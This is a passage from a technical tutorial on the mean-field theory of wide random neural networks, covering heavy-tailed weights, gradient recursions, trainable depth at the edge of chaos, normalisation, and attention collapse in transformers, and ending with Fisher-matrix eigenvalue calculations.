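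There are two exceptions. Each unit has only one bias, so there is no averaging over biases, and a non-Gaussian bias distribution affects the pre-activation's distribution at any width. The second exception is the first layer, where each pre-activation sums over the input components, whose number does not grow with the width of the hidden layers. If an input has only one non-zero component, the first pre-activation (bias aside) is one weight times that component, so it has the weight's distribution, scaled by that component. The example's inputs spread over 1,000 components, so the second exception hardly affects it.

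Suppose uniform weights of the same variance replace the Gaussian ones in the example's second layer. Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of tail weight, is zero for a Gaussian distribution and $-1.2$ for a uniform one. For fixed activations, summing over 1,000 ReLU units shrinks the $-1.2$ to about $-0.007$. The 7 per cent fluctuation in the shared variance contributes about $+0.015$ on its own, so the finite width matters more here than the choice between uniform and Gaussian weights.

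A general guarantee is much harder to obtain. Balasubramanian and Ross (2026), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the distance between a finite network's outputs, on a fixed set of inputs, and their Gaussian limit. Their measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance, roughly the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem covers Lipschitz nonlinearities, meaning those with bounded slope, and requires slightly more than a finite fourth moment for the weights before the last layer. It thus includes the uniform weights that many people use to initialise networks and the two-valued weights of some quantised ones. When all weight moments are finite and all hidden widths are proportional to $n$, the distance shrinks at least as fast as

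$$n^{-(1/6)^{L-1}+\epsilon}$$

for any $\epsilon>0$.

For $L=3$ the exponent is close to $-1/36$. Halving the bound would then require a network about 70 billion times as wide, so the bound is not useful at width 1,000. For Gaussian weights, Balasubramanian and Ross collect results with rates of $n^{-1/2}$, and $n^{-1}$ when the limiting covariance matrix has full rank. They attribute their own slow rate mostly to the proof, which switches between two measures of distance at every layer and loses a factor in the exponent each time. They suggest that $n^{-1/2}$ is presumably optimal, but warn that the true rate may be slower without further assumptions. The theorem is useful because it establishes convergence with an explicit rate for general weights, but the kurtosis calculation is a better guide to the size of the error in practice.

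### When the weight variance is infinite

The essential requirement is finite variance. Heavy-tailed distributions can violate it, for example when the probability of a weight larger than $t$ falls off like $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha<2$. The ordinary central limit theorem then fails. *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) restates the generalised version, in which suitably scaled sums of such symmetric variables tend to $\alpha$-stable distributions. These have the characteristic function $e^{-|\sigma t|^\alpha}$ for a scale $\sigma$, and include the Gaussian at $\alpha=2$ and the Cauchy distribution at $\alpha=1$.

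Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, proved that deep networks with stable weights converge to a stable process instead of a Gaussian one. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks*, extended this to any symmetric weights with tails of the right kind. Several parts of the Gaussian calculation have to change. Dividing the weights by $\sqrt M$ no longer keeps signals at a fixed size, and the divisor must grow roughly as $M^{1/\alpha}$. With Cauchy weights and the usual $\sqrt M$, pre-activations would still grow with the square root of the width. The variance $q^l$ is infinite, so the theory follows the scale $\sigma_l$ instead:

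$$\sigma_l^\alpha = \sigma_{B}^\alpha + c_\alpha\int |\phi(y)|^\alpha\,\mu_{l-1}(dy),$$

where $\mu_{l-1}$ is the stable distribution of the previous layer's pre-activations, $\sigma_B$ is the scale of the biases and $c_\alpha$ is a known constant. The structure is the same as before, with the power $\alpha$ in place of 2. The main theorem of Jung and colleagues assumes a bounded nonlinearity such as tanh.

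With heavy-tailed weights, one connection can also determine most of a unit's input. Among 1,000 standard Gaussian draws, the largest typically has size 3.4, while the sum typically has size 21. Among 1,000 standard Cauchy draws, the largest typically has size about 920 and the sum about 1,000. *Deep Stable neural networks* (2021) connects this with Neal's observation that heavy-tailed weights can represent "hidden features", an ability Gaussian weights lose at infinite width.

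In some heavy-tailed models, even the layer averages stay random. *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) obtains an elliptical $\alpha$-stable limit, which is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random scale. Two draws of an infinitely wide network then have different signal sizes for the same input, so no single value of $q^l$ describes both. Standard initialisation schemes all have finite variance, so this cannot happen at the start of ordinary training. Finding out whether training produces weights with such tails requires measurements on trained networks.

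## Following gradients backwards and choosing the weight variances

Training changes each weight in proportion to a derivative. If the derivatives shrink or grow a thousandfold between the output and the first layer, the network trains badly, even when its activations have a sensible size. The derivatives follow a recursion much like the one for activations, but it runs from the output back to the first layer.

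### The backward recursion

Take a single output $f$ and write $\delta_i^l = \partial f/\partial u_i^l$ for its derivative with respect to a pre-activation. At the output this is 1. Below the output, the chain rule gives

$$\delta_i^l = \phi'(u_i^l)\sum_j W_{ji}^{l+1}\,\delta_j^{l+1}.$$

The order parameters of the backward pass are the size of these derivatives for one input and their overlap for two:

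$$\tilde q_a^l = \sum_i \big(\delta_i^l(a)\big)^2, \qquad \tilde q_{ab}^l = \sum_i \delta_i^l(a)\,\delta_i^l(b).$$

They are sums over a layer, not averages, because each unit of a wider layer has a smaller effect on the output. Square the chain rule and average over the weights. The cross terms vanish because the weights are independent with mean zero, and each squared weight contributes $\sigma_w^2/M$. Adding up the $M$ units of layer $l$ cancels the $M$, which leaves

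$$\tilde q_a^l = \sigma_w^2\,\tilde q_a^{l+1}\int Dz\;\phi'\big(\sqrt{q_a^l}\,z\big)^2, \qquad \tilde q_{ab}^l = \sigma_w^2\,\tilde q_{ab}^{l+1}\int Dz_1Dz_2\;\phi'(u_a)\,\phi'(u_b),$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the same correlated Gaussians as in the forward overlap map. Once the signal size has settled at $q^*$, the factor in the first formula is $\chi_1$. The recursion is linear, so it also holds for the derivatives of a loss, with a different starting value at the output. Schoenholz and colleagues, who derived it, average over units instead of summing, so their version has an extra ratio of neighbouring widths.

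For the ReLU, $\phi'$ is 1 or 0, so both integrals are probabilities. One pre-activation is positive with probability $\frac12$, and two with correlation $c$ are both positive with probability $\frac14+\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin c$. In the running example, the factor $\sigma_w^2=2$ doubles both values.

| Layer | Correlation before $\phi$ | Factor for the overlap | Gradient size | Gradient overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
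| Output | 0.494 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 0.318 | 0.603 | 1 | 0.603 |
| First hidden layer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.302 |

The middle row is easy to check by hand. In the second hidden layer, $\delta_i$ is the output weight of unit $i$ if the unit is active and zero if it isn't. About 500 units are active and each squared weight averages 0.002, so the sum of $\delta_i^2$ is about 1. In a single draw, the sum typically differs from 1 by 7 per cent. Half the derivatives are exactly zero, so their histogram is far from Gaussian. Schoenholz and colleagues note that backward derivatives are typically not Gaussian even in very wide layers.

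The overlap shrinks toward the earlier layers because two inputs activate different sets of units. With ten weight layers instead of three, the first hidden layer would still have gradient size 1, but an overlap of only 0.04. For large $l$, the overlap is multiplied by about $1-3/l$ at layer $l$, so the overlap in the first layer falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube of the depth. A deep ReLU network at the edge of chaos therefore preserves gradient size, but the gradients of unrelated inputs become almost orthogonal in the early layers.

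### The gradient-independence assumption

One step in the derivation looks wrong because it averages over $W^{l+1}$ as if those weights were independent of $\delta^{l+1}$. But $\delta^{l+1}$ contains $\phi'(u^{l+1})$, and the forward pass computed $u^{l+1}$ using $W^{l+1}$. A ReLU unit is active when its incoming weights line up with the activations below, so whether it passes a gradient back depends on the same weights that multiply that gradient next.

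Schoenholz and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the backward pass uses a fresh, independent draw of every weight matrix. They likened this to feedback alignment, a training method that does use separate random weights for the backward pass. Later papers call this the gradient-independence assumption. For several years, the main argument for it was that its predictions matched simulations.

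Yang (2020) explained the agreement in *Tensor Programs II* with a theorem that covers any network built from matrix multiplications and nonlinearities, provided that the nonlinearities and their derivatives grow no faster than a polynomial. At infinite width, calculations that use the assumption give the right answer if the output layer passes a simple check: its weights have mean zero, are independent of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network. A matrix $W$ can interact with its own transpose only along a path through the output weights, and any term from this interaction in which an output weight appears only once averages to zero. The running example passes the check.

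Yang also gives a network that fails it. All its first-layer activations equal 1. The second layer multiplies them by a Gaussian matrix $W$ with variance $1/M$ and squares each result, and the output is the plain average of the squares. The output weights are thus all $1/M$ and not random. The derivative with respect to the first-layer activations $h$, multiplied by $M$ to give it a fixed size, is

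$$2\,W^{\top}W h .$$

If $W^{\top}$ were independent of $W$, each component would have mean 0 and variance 4. But component $i$ contains the term $2\sum_j W_{ji}^2$, which is close to 2 and does not average to zero. Each component therefore has mean 2 and variance 4, so its mean square is 8, twice what the recursion gives. Increasing the width does not correct this discrepancy, but using random output weights with mean zero does, because they remove the mean.

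*Tensor Programs III* (2020) gives a rule for both cases. When a matrix $A$ built from $W$ and $W^{\top}$ acts on a vector $h$ that is independent of $W$, each component of the result behaves like $\tau h_i$ plus zero-mean noise, where $\tau$ is the trace of $A$ divided by $M$. For $W^{\top}$ alone, $\tau$ tends to zero and the assumption is harmless. For $W^{\top}W$, $\tau$ is 1, which explains the missing 2. Ordinary designs can also fail the check. For example, a language model that reuses its input embedding matrix as its output layer fails the check as stated, because its output weights appear elsewhere in the network.

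The first proof, in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019), left out batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by its statistics over a batch of inputs, because the gradient of this operation has singularities. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) used the assumption anyway and found excellent agreement with simulation. Yang's 2020 paper includes batch normalisation in its list, and its simulations approach the predicted kernels as width increases from 64 to 8,192.

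This analysis applies to the initial weights. Each gradient step adds products of forward and backward signals to the weights, so the two passes soon share more than their random initial weights. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) develops a theory of training with feature learning, in which the independence assumption amounts to setting the terms that link the forward and backward signals to zero. Outside the kernel regime, this is an approximation that Yang's theorem does not justify.

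### How deep a network can train

With the sizes settled, the recursion multiplies the squared gradient by $\chi_1$ at every layer, so

$$\tilde q^l = \tilde q^L\,e^{-(L-l)/\xi_\nabla}, \qquad \xi_\nabla^{-1} = -\ln\chi_1 .$$

Gradients vanish in the ordered phase, explode in the chaotic phase and keep their size at the edge between them. Over 50 layers, the squared gradient shrinks to about a millionth in the ordered tanh network of the previous section ($\chi_1=0.76$) and grows more than ten thousand times in the chaotic one ($\chi_1=1.21$). The overlap of two gradients decays over the forward correlation scale $\xi_c$, which equals the depth scale for gradient size in the ordered phase but not in the chaotic phase.

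Schoenholz and colleagues tested the gradient formula on random networks with 240 layers of 300 units, using the cross-entropy loss on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The squared gradient changed exponentially over many orders of magnitude, and the measured rates matched $\xi_\nabla$ except close to the edge. They attribute those deviations mainly to finite width.

They then hypothesised that a network can be trained only if information about the inputs reaches the output and information about the gradients reaches the first layer, which requires a depth not much larger than $\xi_c$. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10 to 300 layers, $\sigma_w^2$ between 1 and 4, and $\sigma_b^2=0.05$. They chose the learning rates by a grid search from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD) they used $10^{-3}$ up to about 200 layers and $10^{-4}$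 beyond, and for RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, they used $10^{-5}$.

The map of training accuracy against depth and $\sigma_w^2$ had a clear boundary near

$$L \approx 6\,\xi_c .$$

The boundary stayed close to this line after 200 and 14,000 steps of SGD on MNIST, after 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10, and after 300 steps of RMSProp on MNIST. Networks nearer the edge also trained faster. The networks that trained successfully fitted their training data completely and reached test accuracies of 98 per cent on MNIST and 55 per cent on CIFAR-10, though the experiment was designed to test whether networks train rather than how well they generalise.

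The 6 is empirical. At that depth the correlation signal has shrunk by a factor of $e^6\approx 400$, and Schoenholz and colleagues say they don't know why training should fail at about that point. They call the bound universal, but their evidence comes from only two image datasets, two optimisers and one family of architectures.

A dropout experiment greatly strengthens the case for $\xi_c$. Near the edge, dropout keeps gradient sizes stable but destroys the correlations, so $\xi_\nabla$ and $\xi_c$ give opposite predictions for very deep networks. When Schoenholz and colleagues dropped just 1 per cent of units, networks deeper than about 100 layers stopped training, and $\xi_c$ correctly predicted the boundary between trainable and untrainable networks at each of three dropout levels. Training therefore requires similar inputs to have similar gradients, in addition to stable gradient sizes.

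### Choosing σ_w² and σ_b²

The theory and the experiments combine into a short procedure.

1. Choose the nonlinearity and a small $\sigma_b^2$ (0.05 in the experiments above, 0 for the ReLU). Run the edge-of-chaos iteration to find $\sigma_w^2$.
2. Compute the slope of the variance map at $q^*$. It should be below 1, so that small errors in signal size die out.
3. Compute $\xi_c$ for the variances that you will actually use, and check that the planned depth is below about $6\xi_c$.
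4. Draw one network at its real width and plot the squared activations and gradients by layer.

For tanh with $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, the edge is at $\sigma_w^2=1.76$. At $\sigma_w^2=1$ the depth scale $\xi_c$ is 3.6 layers, so the depth limit is about 22 layers. At $\sigma_w^2=3$ the limit is about 54 layers. A 100-layer network needs $\xi_c$ of about 17 layers, which in the ordered phase means $\chi_1$ of at least 0.94. Finite width also shifts the edge slightly, which is one reason for the last step.

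For the ReLU with zero bias, the correlation map doesn't depend on $\sigma_w^2$, so the third step is to check the total gradient factor $(\sigma_w^2/2)^{L-1}$ instead. Careful tuning of the variances hardly matters in a shallow network. With $\sigma_w^2=1$ in the running example, the squared gradient would fall to a quarter by the first hidden layer, which a larger learning rate could easily make up for. Tuning matters in a deep network because, with 50 hidden layers, even $\sigma_w^2=1.8$ leaves only half a per cent of the squared gradient.

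In *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations*, Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues (2024) found natural nonlinearities that fail the second step. They wanted most activations in each layer to be zero, since sparse vectors save computation, and the obvious choice is a shifted ReLU, $\max(0, x-\tau)$. If a fraction $s$ of the activations is zero, the edge for this nonlinearity lies at $\sigma_w^2 = 1/(1-s)$. There the variance map has slope exactly 1 and curves upwards, so a variance slightly below $q^*$ returns to it, but one slightly above keeps growing. With 85 per cent zeros, a 10 per cent excess doubles in about a dozen layers and then grows ever faster. Random fluctuations at finite width are enough to start this growth, and very deep networks of this kind almost always fail to train.

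The remedy is to clip the activations at a maximum $m$, which brings the slope below 1 while $\chi_1$ stays at 1. With clipping, fully connected networks matched the accuracy of an ordinary ReLU network even when 85 per cent of their activations were zero. Convolutional networks matched it with 70 per cent zeros, but lost about 4 per cent of accuracy with 85 per cent. The clipping level needs care, because a large $m$ brings the slope back towards 1 and some values create a second fixed point.

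### Lopsided first predictions

An untrained classifier often assigns most of its inputs to the same class. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi named this initial guessing bias in 2024. Its cause is the constant output offset described in the previous section. Bassi, Albert and colleagues (2025), in *When the Left Foot Leads to the Right Path*, connected it to the edge of chaos. For independent Gaussian inputs and infinite width, they proved that the offsets have variance $q_{ab}$, which leaves $q_a - q_{ab}$ for the differences between inputs. The ratio of the two measures the bias:

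$$\gamma = \frac{q_{ab}}{q_a-q_{ab}} = \frac{c}{1-c}.$$

With two outputs, the fraction of inputs that a network assigns to the first class is $\Phi(\sqrt\gamma\,z)$, where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution and $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable that changes with each draw of the weights. (Bassi and colleagues print $\gamma/2$ under the root, but that conflicts with their result that the fraction is uniform when $\gamma=1$.) If the running example had a second output, its $\gamma$ would be 0.98. The fraction would be almost uniform between 0 and 1, and about one draw in five would put over 90 per cent of inputs in a single class. In a ReLU network of about 20 layers, where $c$ is 0.95, six draws in ten would put over 99 per cent in one class.

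At the edge of chaos, $c$ tends to 1 with depth, so $\gamma$ grows without limit. Bassi and colleagues conclude that the best starting point for training a very deep network is a heavily biased one, contrary to the 2024 suggestion that neutral networks learn fastest. The chaotic tanh network from the earlier table has $\gamma=0.43$ and treats the classes fairly evenly, but its gradients explode. Ordered networks are also biased, and the bias persists because their gradients vanish. At the edge, the gradients are stable, so training can remove the bias quickly.

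The bias therefore does not change the recommended variances. Lopsided predictions at step zero are normal for a deep network at the edge, so they are not a reason to abandon those variances. But the bias can mislead anyone who tunes by early results. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2025) shows that overall accuracy early in training mostly reflects the class that the network happened to favour at the start. A search that stops early can settle on hyperparameters that suit that class, so it is worth tracking accuracy for each class.

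Bassi and colleagues also work out how pooling moves the edge. Taking the larger of two ReLU activations lowers the required $\sigma_w^2$, and averaging them raises it. For tanh, taking the maximum leaves the required $\sigma_w^2$ unchanged.

### Residual connections

A residual block adds its input back to its output, $h^l = \alpha h^{l-1} + g(h^{l-1})$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the connection. Suppose that the branch $g$ ends in a fresh zero-mean weight matrix. The cross terms between the two paths then average to zero, forwards and backwards, and the squares add:

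$$\hat q^{\,l} = \alpha^2\,\hat q^{\,l-1} + \hat q_g, \qquad \tilde q^{\,l-1} = (\alpha^2+\chi_g)\,\tilde q^{\,l}.$$

Here $\hat q_g$ is the mean square of the branch's output, $\tilde q$ refers to derivatives with respect to $h$, and $\chi_g$ is the gradient factor of the branch alone. With $\alpha=1$ the total factor can't fall below 1, so gradients cannot vanish, but they can easily explode. A branch with one ReLU and one weight matrix at $\sigma_w^2=2$ has $\chi_g=1$, which doubles the squared gradient at every block and multiplies it by about a billion over 30 blocks. Dividing the branch's weight variance by 30 reduces the total growth to a factor of about 2.7. A residual network therefore needs its branches scaled to its depth, or some normalisation.

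Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, apply the forward formula to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector, so the formula tracks the overlap of two tokens in the same text instead of the overlap of two inputs. Their theory predicts a minimum $\alpha$ for each depth, below which all tokens end up with nearly the same vector. They tested it on a 60-layer version of the transformer BERT, with short stories as data. Before training, the average similarity of tokens closely followed the predicted curves for several values of $\alpha$. Networks that started in the region where tokens collapse to nearly the same vector failed to train, while those that started in the region predicted to be trainable succeeded.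 The test used only two starting points per region, so it confirms the regions but gives little information about exactly where their boundaries lie.

### Normalisation

Layer normalisation divides each layer's vector by its own root mean square, after subtracting its mean. For pre-activations in a wide random network that mean is close to zero, so the subtraction has no effect at the start. If the normalisation comes just before the nonlinearity, the forward pass always feeds a Gaussian of variance 1 into $\phi$. The backward pass picks up the same division, and the gradient recursion becomes

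$$\tilde q^l = \tilde q^{l+1}\;\frac{\sigma_w^2\int Dz\,\phi'(z)^2}{\sigma_w^2\int Dz\,\phi(z)^2+\sigma_b^2}.$$

For the ReLU, both integrals are ½, so with layer normalisation and zero bias the factor is 1 for every $\sigma_w^2$. For tanh with zero bias, $\sigma_w^2$ also cancels, but the factor is 1.18, so gradients explode at any weight variance even though the signals have a fixed size.

Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation over the batch. With a large batch of independent inputs, this removes the shared offset, so the denominator contains only the variation between inputs. For the ReLU that is $\sigma_w^2(\frac12-\frac{1}{2\pi})$, and the factor becomes

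$$\frac{1/2}{1/2-1/(2\pi)} = \frac{\pi}{\pi-1} \approx 1.47 .$$

The weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ cancels again, but this time the gradient explodes. Fifty layers multiply the squared gradient by about 200 million. Francazi and colleagues cite *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* for the same conclusion, that tuning the initial variances alone cannot bring a batch-normalised network to the edge of chaos. Residual connections are one way to avoid the explosion, since they give the gradient a path around the normalised layers.

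Placement matters for the initial bias. Francazi and colleagues proved the following for ReLU networks with independent Gaussian inputs.

| | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Moderate bias at any depth | Balanced predictions |
| Layer normalisation | Bias grows with depth | Balanced predictions |

The forward maps explain the pattern. Normalising after the ReLU subtracts the positive mean that makes unrelated inputs correlated. Batch normalisation before the ReLU resets the correlation to about zero at each layer, and the next ReLU raises it back to 0.318. Layer normalisation before the ReLU only rescales the vectors, so the correlation keeps climbing as it would without normalisation.

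The predicted distributions matched simulations with random inputs and closely matched those with CIFAR-10 images. The match was only qualitative for MNIST, whose images resemble each other much more. Francazi and colleagues also moved batch normalisation after the ReLU in ResNet-9, a small residual network for images that normally has it before. This made training on CIFAR-10 faster and the early predictions more balanced. Normalisation also changes the eigenvalues of $F$, and its placement may matter there for different reasons.

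### Attention

In an attention layer, each token's new vector is a weighted average of "value" vectors, one for each token in the text. The weights $A_s$ are a softmax of scores, so they are positive and sum to 1. The score for token $s$ is the inner product of its "key" vector with the "query" vector of the token being updated. The weights depend on the input and share a common denominator, so the simple Gaussian argument no longer applies. Earlier theories assumed uniform weights or averaged the numerator and the denominator separately. Giorlandino and Goldt use the solution of the random energy model, a physics model with the same mathematical form.

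Let the text have $n$ tokens, let layer normalisation fix their mean square at 1, and let $c$ be the correlation between two tokens. They set the standard deviation of the scores to $\beta\sqrt{\ln n}$. For very long texts, one attention layer changes the correlation to

$$c' = \frac{c}{(1-c)\,Y+c}, \qquad Y = \max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\beta_c}{\beta}\Big), \qquad \beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-c}} .$$

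$Y$ is the average sum of the squared attention weights. Below $\beta_c$, attention spreads over the whole text and $Y$ is zero. Every token receives the same average, so $c'=1$ after a single layer, which is called rank collapse. Above $\beta_c$, each token attends to a few others determined by the random weights, and the tokens stay distinct. This is entropy collapse, which makes training unstable, and residual connections don't fix it. Giorlandino and Goldt therefore recommend small query and key weights together with strong residual connections. Common initialisations already put $\beta$ below $\beta_c$. With score variance 1 and 1,024 tokens, $\beta$ is 0.38, while $\beta_c$ is at least 1.41.

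In the spread-out phase, a residual connection turns immediate collapse into gradual collapse. If $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance parameter of the value weights, combining the two formulas gives

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \Big(1+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\alpha^2}\Big)\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The ratio on both sides is the $\gamma$ of the initial guessing bias. With $\alpha=\sigma_v=1$, this ratio doubles at each attention layer, so ten layers raise a correlation of 0.1 to 0.99, compared with only 0.24 when $\alpha=3$. The layers between attention layers, which apply an ordinary nonlinearity to each token separately, also change the correlation through their own forward map.

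Placing layer normalisation at the start of each branch instead of after each addition also delays the collapse. The sum along the residual path then grows with depth, so each new branch makes up a smaller share of it. Giorlandino and Goldt confirm by calculation that the collapse happens much later with this arrangement, which practitioners had already found easier to train.

The backward pass has a difficulty of its own. If $g$ is the gradient that arrives at a token's output and $v_s$ are the value vectors, the derivative with respect to score $s$ is

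$$A_s\; g\cdot\Big(v_s-\sum_t A_t v_t\Big).$$

It vanishes when all the tokens are identical, as earlier work showed. It is also tiny when the tokens differ but attention is spread out, because each $A_s$ is then about $1/n$. Giorlandino and Goldt predict that the gradients of the query and key weights tend to zero for long texts below $\beta_c$, and in practice below about half of $\beta_c$. They measured query gradients for texts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and widths of 256 to 1,024. After the predicted rescaling, the curves coincided, and the gradients approached zero below half the threshold.

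Large weights freeze attention. Small weights give no gradient, but only at the first step. The token embeddings receive gradients through the residual connections straight away, and once they have moved, the symmetry that made the gradient zero disappears. In training runs with a single attention layer, small initial weights worked and large ones did not.

The theory treats all positions in the text alike, as BERT does. Most current language models let each token attend only to earlier ones. Early tokens in these models average over very few others, so the formulas are approximately right only for the later part of a long text.

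A network that has already collapsed is hard to repair by training. *Force without transmission* (2026) measured the gradients that reach the attention weights in 18 transformers with collapsed tokens. At 12 blocks deep, the training gradient was about 0.008 in the last block and $10^{-8}$ in the first, compared with about 0.07 per block in a healthy network. At 24 blocks it fell to $2\times10^{-11}$, and almost all of what remained acted on the value weights, although ending the averaging requires changing the query and key weights. An extra loss term that rewards distinct tokens produced the opposite pattern, with a gradient of 0.34 in the first block but only 0.0006 in the last, so later blocks averaged away whatever diversity the first ones regained. These networks no longer have independent Gaussian weights, so the measurements don't test the formulas, but they suggest that avoiding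 collapse through the initial variances and residual strengths is much easier than reversing it with a better loss.

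## Computing the mean and largest eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix

Karakida and colleagues found that, for a wide random network with one output, the matrix of inner products between gradients has one value along its diagonal and another everywhere else. The forward and backward recursions give these two values, and a few lines of algebra then give the non-zero eigenvalues of $F$.

### The dual matrix

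Recall that $F = JJ^{\top}/T$, where the columns of $J$ are the output gradients. Its dual is the $T$-by-$T$ matrix

$$F^* = \frac1T J^{\top}J, \qquad F^*_{st} = \frac1T\,\nabla_\theta f(s)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(t).$$

Suppose $F^*a = \lambda a$ for some non-zero $\lambda$. Multiplying both sides by $J$ gives $F(Ja) = \lambda\,(Ja)$, so $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $F$, with eigenvector $Ja$. Multiplying by $J^{\top}$ gives the converse.

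Because each weight derivative is an activation times a backward derivative, the inner product over one layer's weights splits into two separate sums:

$$\sum_{i,j}\delta_i^l(s)\,h_j^{l-1}(s)\,\delta_i^l(t)\,h_j^{l-1}(t) = \Big(\sum_i \delta_i^l(s)\,\delta_i^l(t)\Big)\Big(\sum_j h_j^{l-1}(s)\,h_j^{l-1}(t)\Big) \approx \tilde q_{st}^l\; M_{l-1}\,\hat q_{st}^{l-1}.$$

For $s=t$ the same formula holds with sizes in place of overlaps. Layers may have different widths, so write $M_l = \alpha_l M$ for the input and hidden layers. The network then has about $\alpha M^2$ parameters, where

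$$\alpha = \sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\alpha_l\,\alpha_{l-1}.$$

Adding up all the layers gives diagonal entries of about $\alpha\kappa_1 M/T$ and off-diagonal entries of about $\alpha\kappa_2 M/T$, with

$$\kappa_1 = \frac1\alpha\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_{l-1}\,\tilde q^l\,\hat q^{l-1}, \qquad \kappa_2 = \frac1\alpha\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_{l-1}\,\tilde q_{st}^l\,\hat q_{st}^{l-1}.$$

The sum for $\alpha$ omits the output layer, which has too few weights to change the parameter count much, but the sums for $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ include it because its derivatives are large. $\kappa_1$ sets the squared length of a gradient, $\kappa_2$ sets the inner product of the gradients for two different inputs, and $\kappa_2/\kappa_1$ is the cosine of the angle between those two gradients.

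All the off-diagonal entries are equal because every pair of independent Gaussian inputs has nearly the same overlap, close to zero. If the inputs fell into clusters, pairs within a cluster would have larger entries than other pairs, and a single number $\kappa_2$ could not describe all the off-diagonal entries.

The approximation ignores the biases and the fluctuations of the order parameters. The derivative with respect to a bias is $\delta_i^l$ alone, so the biases contribute $\tilde q_{st}^l$ without the factor of $M$. The order parameters fluctuate by a relative amount of about $1/\sqrt M$, which changes each entry by order $\sqrt M/T$. Karakida and colleagues originally relied on the gradient-independence assumption for the backward overlaps, but Yang's later theorem makes it unnecessary here.

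### Mean, second moment and maximum

The mean eigenvalue $m_\lambda$ is the trace divided by the number of parameters. The dual has $T$ diagonal entries of $\alpha\kappa_1M/T$, so the trace is $\alpha\kappa_1M$ and

$$m_\lambda \approx \frac{\alpha\kappa_1 M}{\alpha M^2} = \frac{\kappa_1}{M}.$$

The squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of the dual's squared entries. There are $T$ on the diagonal and $T(T-1)$ off it, so the mean squared eigenvalue is

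$$s_\lambda \approx \frac{\alpha}{T}\Big(\kappa_1^2+(T-1)\,\kappa_2^2\Big).$$

As the network gets wider, the mean of the eigenvalues shrinks towards zero while their mean square stays the same. None of the eigenvalues is negative, so a small number of them must be very large.

The dual's eigenvectors confirm this. Take the vector whose entries are all 1. Each row of $F^*$ contains one diagonal and $T-1$ off-diagonal entries, so this vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue

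$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \alpha M\left(\frac{T-1}{T}\,\kappa_2+\frac1T\,\kappa_1\right).$$

Any vector whose entries sum to zero is also an eigenvector. There are $T-1$ independent ones, and they share the eigenvalue $\alpha(\kappa_1-\kappa_2)M/T$.

In the running example, all widths are equal, so $\alpha = 2$. The order parameters from the previous two sections give the following terms.

| Weight layer | Gradient size × activation size | Gradient overlap × activation overlap |
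|---|---|---|
| First | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.302 × 0 = 0 |
| Second | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.603 × 0.318 = 0.192 |
| Output | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 0.494 = 0.494 |
| Sum | 3 | 0.686 |

Dividing the sums by $\alpha$ gives $\kappa_1 = 1.5$ and $\kappa_2 \approx 0.343$. The predictions for $M=1000$ and $T=100$ are then:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean of all eigenvalues | 0.0015 |
| Mean squared eigenvalue | 0.278 |
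| Largest eigenvalue | 709 |
| Each of the other 99 non-zero eigenvalues | 23 |

The eigenvalues sum to $709 + 99\times 23.1 \approx 3{,}000$, which matches the trace, $\alpha\kappa_1M$. The largest eigenvalue accounts for 24 per cent of the trace and 90 per cent of the sum of squared eigenvalues. Trainable biases would add only about 2 to it.

The value of 23 is much rougher than the value of 709. Two independent inputs of dimension 1,000 typically have an overlap of about ±0.03, and these chance overlaps alone would spread the 99 eigenvalues from roughly 18 to 30. The spread matters more with more inputs. If $T$ grows in proportion to $M$, the leading value $\alpha(\kappa_1-\kappa_2)M/T$ no longer grows with width, and the neglected terms can be just as large. Here Karakida and colleagues proved, under the gradient-independence assumption, that the eigenvalues below the outliers grow no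 faster than $\sqrt M$. The outliers grow like $M$, so they are always well separated from the other eigenvalues in a wide enough network.

### How much of the flatness is counting

The mean eigenvalue of 0.0015 suggests that the network hardly reacts to most changes in its weights, but it is this small largely because the example has far more parameters than gradients. With 100 gradients and about 2,003,000 parameters, at least 99.995 per cent of the eigenvalues are zero, whatever the weights are. The 100 that can differ from zero average 30. Beyond this count, the theory gives the trace of 3,000 and how it divides between one direction and the other 99.

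At most $CT$ eigenvalues can be non-zero. This limit explains less as the number of inputs $T$ grows, because it rises with $T$ while the trace does not. Since no eigenvalue is negative, the trace limits the number that can reach a value $k$ to at most $\alpha\kappa_1CM/k$. In the example, at most 3,000 of the two million eigenvalues can reach 1, even with unlimited inputs. With more than 3,000 inputs, this limit is stricter than $CT$, and unlike $CT$ it depends on the network.

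Symmetries of the network explain much of the remaining flatness. In a network without nonlinearities, inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged. Such a network has millions of weights but computes only a linear map, so $F$ has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as that map has entries. For a linear version of the example, this limit is 1,000, the input dimension times the number of outputs.

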